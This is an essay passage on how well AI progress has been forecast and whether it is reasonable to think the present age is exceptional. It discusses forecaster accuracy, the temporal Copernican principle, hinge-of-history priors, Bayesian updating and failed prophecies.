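The most direct evidence comes from recorded predictions about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores some of the predictions that 169 people made in 2022. Some were experts in a relevant field, and others were "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3 per cent and the experts 8.6 per cent. Across this and three other AI tests, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent and the experts 24.6 per cent.

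The same improvements in AI probably raised all four scores, so the superforecasters' errors are closer to one large mistake than to four. If the results had been independent, their figures would have implied a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all four would occur. The superforecasters did not underestimate technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did, and they greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air by 2024. Over all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did no better than if they had assumed that nothing would change.

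Forecasts of AI have mostly stayed too low since then. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would first solve an open mathematical problem as important as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. It seems to have solved one in September 2026, though confirming the result could take several years, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had been more optimistic than most about FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and in 2025 he predicted a score of 32 per cent by the end of 2026. AI had reached 94 per cent by September. He attributes part of his error to not fully appreciating that a rise from 2 to 4 per cent was as big a step as one from 10 to 20, an explanation that recalls the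 pollution experiment.

Experts who frequently update their forecasts have also been surprised. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel predicted in April and May how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year. Task length was measured by the time a human expert would need. The experts' median answer was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, testers had already measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

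Some well-known predictions have failed in the opposite direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five famous predictions that have been settled, four of which overestimated how much would happen and how soon. One was the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists. The site is unsigned and picks the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the boldest, so its count is weak evidence about forecasters in general. It does show how much the verdict depends on whose predictions one collects. Todd found that the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, and that what they promised within six months usually took six to eighteen.

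Most of these forecasts concern what AI can do, which is easier to score than its effects on society. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. In Ricardo's time, too, the machines were already remarkable but the average person was hardly any richer. The factories were a better guide to the coming century than incomes were. But the nuclear power stations of 1954 were also remarkable, and electricity did not become too cheap to meter, so remarkable machines do not always have the economic effects people expect.

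Success with near-term questions also does not show who is right about the larger one. The Forecasting Research Institute found no link between people's accuracy on the 2022 questions and their views about long-run dangers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that nobody can yet score forecasts of human-level AI, because it has not arrived, and that someone good at predicting test scores may be bad at predicting something so loosely defined. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) argues that a trend in test scores yields a meaningful date only if the scores are comparable over time, but researchers keep replacing the tests.

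In spring 2026 the experts on the institute's panel gave a 35 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would matter about as much as electricity, and the same chance that it would matter at least as much as agriculture. Panel members who had also answered nine months earlier now gave higher estimates of AI's importance, though the experts among them raised theirs only slightly. These experts have noticed that something large is happening, but they remain divided over whether it is as important as electricity or more so.

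## Whether it is reasonable to think one's own age exceptional

Some sceptics think they can doubt forecasts of an AI transformation without studying AI. In *The Temporal Copernican Principle* (2024), the American essayist Freddie deBoer argued that nobody should expect to live in a special period. He named his rule after the principle in cosmology that humans do not observe the universe from a privileged place.

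Modern humans have existed for about 250,000 years, and deBoer allowed them another 50,000. A long life of 100 years is one three-thousandth of that total, or 0.033 per cent (he mistakenly wrote 0.33 per cent). If the most important moment in history could fall anywhere in those 300,000 years, it almost certainly falls outside any given lifetime. He concluded that someone who places it in their own lifetime is making an extraordinary claim and needs extraordinary evidence.

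### Years, people or inventions

Scott Alexander, whom deBoer had criticised, replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* that the answer depends on whether one counts years or people. Counting years is right for asteroids, which are as likely to strike in one century as in another, but counting people makes more sense for things that people do. About 8 billion of the roughly 115 billion people ever born are alive now. That is 7 per cent, about two hundred times deBoer's figure. If the greatest playwright in history is equally likely to be anyone ever born, there is a 7 per cent chance that he or she is alive today.

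Alexander preferred to measure invention by economic growth. World output has risen from about $40 trillion to $120 trillion a year since deBoer was born, so two-thirds of the whole increase has happened in his lifetime. But this measure would make a slightly better tractor count for more than the invention of farming. Alexander therefore used proportional growth, and estimated that about 15 per cent of all technical and economic progress has happened in deBoer's lifetime. Changes as large as the agricultural and industrial revolutions have happened twice, so he doubled this figure to estimate a 30 per cent chance of another in one lifetime.

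The 30 per cent is much less certain than the 7 per cent because it relies on two past cases and on guesses about the size of ancient economies. A tripling is 16 per cent of the world economy's proportional growth if the economy has grown a thousandfold since some starting date, but less than 10 per cent if it has grown a hundred-thousandfold. Both figures are still hundreds of times larger than deBoer's, so he cannot dismiss the claim as absurd from the start.

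Counting people also has a weakness, because it leaves out everyone not yet born. Suppose that humanity survives for deBoer's further 50,000 years, with a steady population of 8 billion and lives of 80 years. Another 5 trillion people will be born, and those alive today will make up 0.16 per cent of everyone who ever lives. Including them cuts the figure more than fortyfold, though it is still nearly five times deBoer's. Future people matter to the claim that AI is the most important invention ever, but not to the claim that it is the most important so far.

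### The most influential people who will ever live

The philosopher Derek Parfit made the larger kind of claim when he wrote that "we live during the hinge of history". He thought that if people got through the next few centuries, their descendants could spread through the galaxy. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher, gave this claim a practical meaning in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2020). He called a time influential if someone who spends a given sum directly at that time can expect to do a great deal of good. People who care about the distant future should spend their money now if no later time will be more influential. Otherwise they might do better to invest it for their successors, since money that earns 5 per cent a year grows about 17,000-fold in two centuries.

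MacAskill thought the claim should start with a very low prior, which is the probability someone gives it before looking at the specific evidence. He reasoned that each of us should start as if equally likely to be any of the people who will ever live. If humanity settles a thousandth of the stars in the galaxy, a trillion trillion people may be yet to live. The chance of being among the million most influential is then one in a million trillion, about the same as dealing three royal flushes in a row. With only a hundred trillion people to come, it is one in 100 million. To raise that to one in ten, a person would need evidence about ten million times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. For a well-run medical trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance, that factor is about three.

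MacAskill also found the claim that we live at the hinge of history "fishy". Every order of a shuffled pack of cards is equally unlikely, yet people who see a jumbled order don't doubt what they see. If the cards come out in perfect sequence, they suspect that nobody shuffled the pack, because that would explain the order. In the same way, someone who seems to be living at the hinge of history should suspect an error in their own reasoning. MacAskill's example is Li Si, who urged the king of Qin to conquer his rivals because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

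Li Si is an awkward example of error because he was largely right that the moment was decisive. Qin unified China in 221 BC, and a centralised empire remained the model for Chinese government until 1912. But he was quite wrong about who would benefit, since the Qin dynasty fell within fifteen years of unification.

MacAskill also argued that people have become more influential as they have learned more. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, and had no idea how to protect the distant future. They would have done better to leave their money to us. If knowledge keeps growing, people in later centuries will be better placed than we are, and we should leave our money to them.

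Mogensen (2022) objects in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis* that the tiny prior assumes a vast future population. Those who think this is the hinge of history mostly fear that humanity may soon die out, and then that population would never exist. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the 7.7 billion people then alive are the last. If they are, one in 7,700 of them will be among the million most influential people from now on, so the chance of being in that group is at least one in 77,000. This is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure. It is still small only because it concerns a million individuals. If the whole generation has a 10 per cent chance of being the last, there is at least a 10 per cent chance that no later generation will be more influential.

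MacAskill's prior also has little bearing on whether AI will be transformative in Karnofsky's sense. The industrial revolution was a turning point even if something larger comes later, and AI could be another turning point without being the most influential event in history.

MacAskill has since moved away from his scepticism. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said he took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years. In his informal comparison, people who study what drives a particular trend had done better on the coronavirus, solar power and AI than people who treat the present as typical. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which he co-wrote, argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years.

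MacAskill's informal tally is weak evidence, because successes are easier to remember than failures, and he regretted not having kept a proper one. His argument from investment is better. AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy into a large one, which can happen only once, so the coming years will contain an unusual amount of effort. That makes success more likely in this period than in most others, though the effort may still fail.

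### Growth that cannot last

In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky challenges the assumption that the present is normal. The economies of rich countries have grown by about 2 per cent a year for longer than anyone can remember, doubling roughly every 35 years. He asks what would happen if the world economy grew at this rate for another 8,200 years, which is less time than people have been farming.

If the economy grew by 2 percent a year for 8,200 years, it would grow by a factor of 1.02^8,200. The base-10 logarithm of 1.02 is about 0.0086, and 8,200 times this is about 70.5, so the economy would be roughly 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. The galaxy contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time. Each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's.

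Some readers answered that people can create more value without using more matter. Karnofsky takes up this objection in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. It is sound over a century or two, since a better song or medicine needs no more atoms than a worse one. Over 8,200 years, though, continued growth would require the value produced per atom to exceed that of everything the world now produces.

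Others asked why a limit thousands of years away should matter now. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky replies that he tries to view history as an observer billions of years old would, and to such an observer the present rate of growth has only just begun. This is a good reason to regard such growth as a passing phase, but it does not show when the phase will end. Karnofsky thinks it could end in stagnation, an explosion of even faster growth, or collapse. His calculation is also consistent with a gentle slowdown beginning in 2400, and deBoer thinks technological and economic growth has been slowing since about 1970.

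This calculation suggests a more sensible starting figure than deBoer's. If growth at this rate can last for at most 82 more centuries, and is equally likely to end in any of them, the chance that it ends in this one is a little over 1 per cent. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* also cites an estimate based only on how long and how hard people have tried to build human-level AI, not on what AI can do. Because researchers began in about 1956, the next few decades will contain a large part of all the effort ever made, so success in that time is more likely than it would be after thousands of years of failure. The estimate gave an 8 per cent chance of success by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100.

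### How evidence moves a low prior

Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a transformation is coming, or odds of 1 to 99. They then see evidence that is 50 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the odds by 50 gives 50 to 99, which is a probability of 50/149, or about 34 per cent.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 ages come just before a transformation. The evidence appears in all 100, and in 2 per cent of the other 9,900, which is 198. A person who sees the evidence is therefore in one of 298 ages, and a transformation follows 100 of them.

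Strong evidence can therefore quickly overturn a low prior. Alexander's example is a baby with a 0.05 per cent chance of being born in Los Angeles, who should disregard that figure on seeing the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward. But the prior still matters when the evidence is less decisive. Evidence that multiplies the odds by 50 raises a prior of one in 1,000 to only about 5 per cent, but raises a prior of 10 per cent to about 85 per cent.

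The factor matters just as much and is easy to overestimate. If equally impressive evidence appears in one ordinary age in five, the factor is at most 5, and someone who started at 1 per cent should end at about 5 per cent at most. People also cannot multiply the factors for signs that share a cause, such as rising scores on similar AI tests. The disagreement between deBoer and Alexander thus depends less on priors than on how often people in ordinary times have had equally good reasons to expect a transformation.

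### Prophets who were wrong

People in ordinary times have often been certain that the end was near. Joachim's followers expected the last age to begin in 1260. The American preacher William Miller concluded from the Book of Daniel that Christ would soon return, and tens of thousands of people waited for him on 22 October 1844. Harold Camping, a Christian broadcaster in California, predicted the Day of Judgement for 21 May 2011, then changed his date for the end of the world to October.

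Forecasts about AI have also failed. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Such failures hurt the field's reputation, and the computer scientist Niklaus Wirth compared it to astrology. However, Karnofsky cites a review of past forecasts which found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973. Few experts afterwards discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, so the common picture of researchers always promising it within a few years is exaggerated.

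This record is a strong reason to give almost no weight to conviction, since people are convinced whether or not anything is about to happen, but it is a weaker reason to dismiss a forecast made on other grounds. Nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so every such prediction on record will have failed, however great the danger was. Miller also relied on a text that had been available for two thousand years, and readers in any century could have made similar calculations. AI systems that settle open mathematical problems did not exist in earlier centuries, so we can infer little from failed prophecies about how often such evidence misleads.

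The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2006) has suggested why each age produces its own prophets. He listed the main events in human history and found that the gaps between them kept halving. The series converges on about 2040, when history would seem to reach infinite speed. Measured in lifetimes of 80 years, people left Africa 512 lifetimes before that date, began farming 128 before it and invented writing 64 before it. The industrial revolution and the computer followed at ever shorter intervals.

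Schmidhuber then gave two reasons to distrust his own list. He was born in 1963 and very much wanted to see the great event, so he may have picked out patterns that placed it within his lifetime. He also suspected that human memory and history books give equal space to longer stretches of time the further back they go. A book might devote one chapter to the last 40 years, one to the 80 years before that and one to the previous 160. Its main events will seem to come faster as they approach the date of writing, whenever that is. A scholar who used the same method in 1500 would have found history converging on about 1540. Schmidhuber suggested that this may be why there has never been "a shortage of prophets".

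His remark counts against any argument that relies on lists of great events. Karnofsky makes such an argument when he notes that 553 of the 654 pages in Isaac Asimov's chronicle of science and discovery cover the years after 1500, though he admits that such books may favour the recent past. The remark is much weaker against arguments that rely on measurements. Historians can only estimate ancient populations and harvests roughly, but growth of 2 per cent a year cannot have been normal for the whole of the past 10,000 years, however selectively people remember the past. If output had grown at that rate even since the time of Christ, it would have started at far less than the food one person needs.

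### Arguments from motive

Both sides also explain away their opponents' beliefs. DeBoer suggests that people who expect a transformation need their times to be important because they want to be important themselves. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), Lindsay compares talk of human-level AI to religious prophecy, with a machine replacing the messiah and uploaded minds replacing eternal life. Löwith had said much the same about Hegel and Marx. Lindsay adds that such talk is profitable. AI companies use it to attract investment, and arms manufacturers can sell weapons by warning that China may win the AI race. Even calls for regulation may help established companies, since new rules are harder on small competitors.

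*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares the rhetoric of Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* with that of an essay that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published a few weeks earlier. Both essays present advanced AI as the next step in humanity's long progress, which makes the choices of particular companies look like the course of history. Amodei criticises people who talk about AI like prophets and then predicts the defeat of most diseases. Barkett sees no bad faith in this, and says that the accuracy of the predictions is outside the paper's scope.

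An interested party's statement is weak evidence because the speaker might have made it even if it were false. If the head of an AI company would predict a transformation whether or not one was coming, the prediction has a factor of 1 and neither raises nor lowers the odds. A company that expects to profit from a transformation may still be right that one is coming. Lindsay separately argues that the chance of human-level AI by 2041 is about zero because machines do not care about anything. The financial motives of AI companies do not support that argument, and it is doubtful because a machine might do most people's jobs without caring about anything.

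In *History is Long and There's Nothing Special About Now*, deBoer used the same motive to explain why people believe Fukuyama. On his account, people who think history ended in their lifetime and people who think it will soon start again are both flattering themselves. Because this motive explains the two opposite beliefs equally well, it cannot show which of them is false.

Sceptics face the opposite charge, that they are complacent and reject the forecasts because they cannot imagine that their way of life might end. Karnofsky thinks that nearly all news and analysis assumes "Business As Usual", in which the world changes noticeably but never too fast to keep up with. He compares people today to passengers on a plane speeding down a runway who discuss how to make their seatbelts comfortable. Nietzsche's latecomers and Cowen's sheltered Americans can be suspected of the same complacency.

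This describes some sceptics but not deBoer. He thinks liberal capitalism will pass away as feudalism did, though he doesn't expect to live to see it, and he allows that AI might transform human relations so completely that Fukuyama seems like a relic. Narayanan and Kapoor are not complacent in this sense either, since they give detailed reasons for expecting AI to spread slowly. Even a complacent sceptic may be right, because most years turn out much like the year before.

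Suspicion of motives can still justify some precautions. An investor who hears a forecast from someone selling AI can ask for evidence that does not depend on the seller's word, such as a computer-checked proof or a test run by outsiders. A government that suspects itself of complacency can decide in advance which developments would change its plans, such as AI systems doing most of the work of a large profession. Otherwise, officials may accept each new development as normal and never act.
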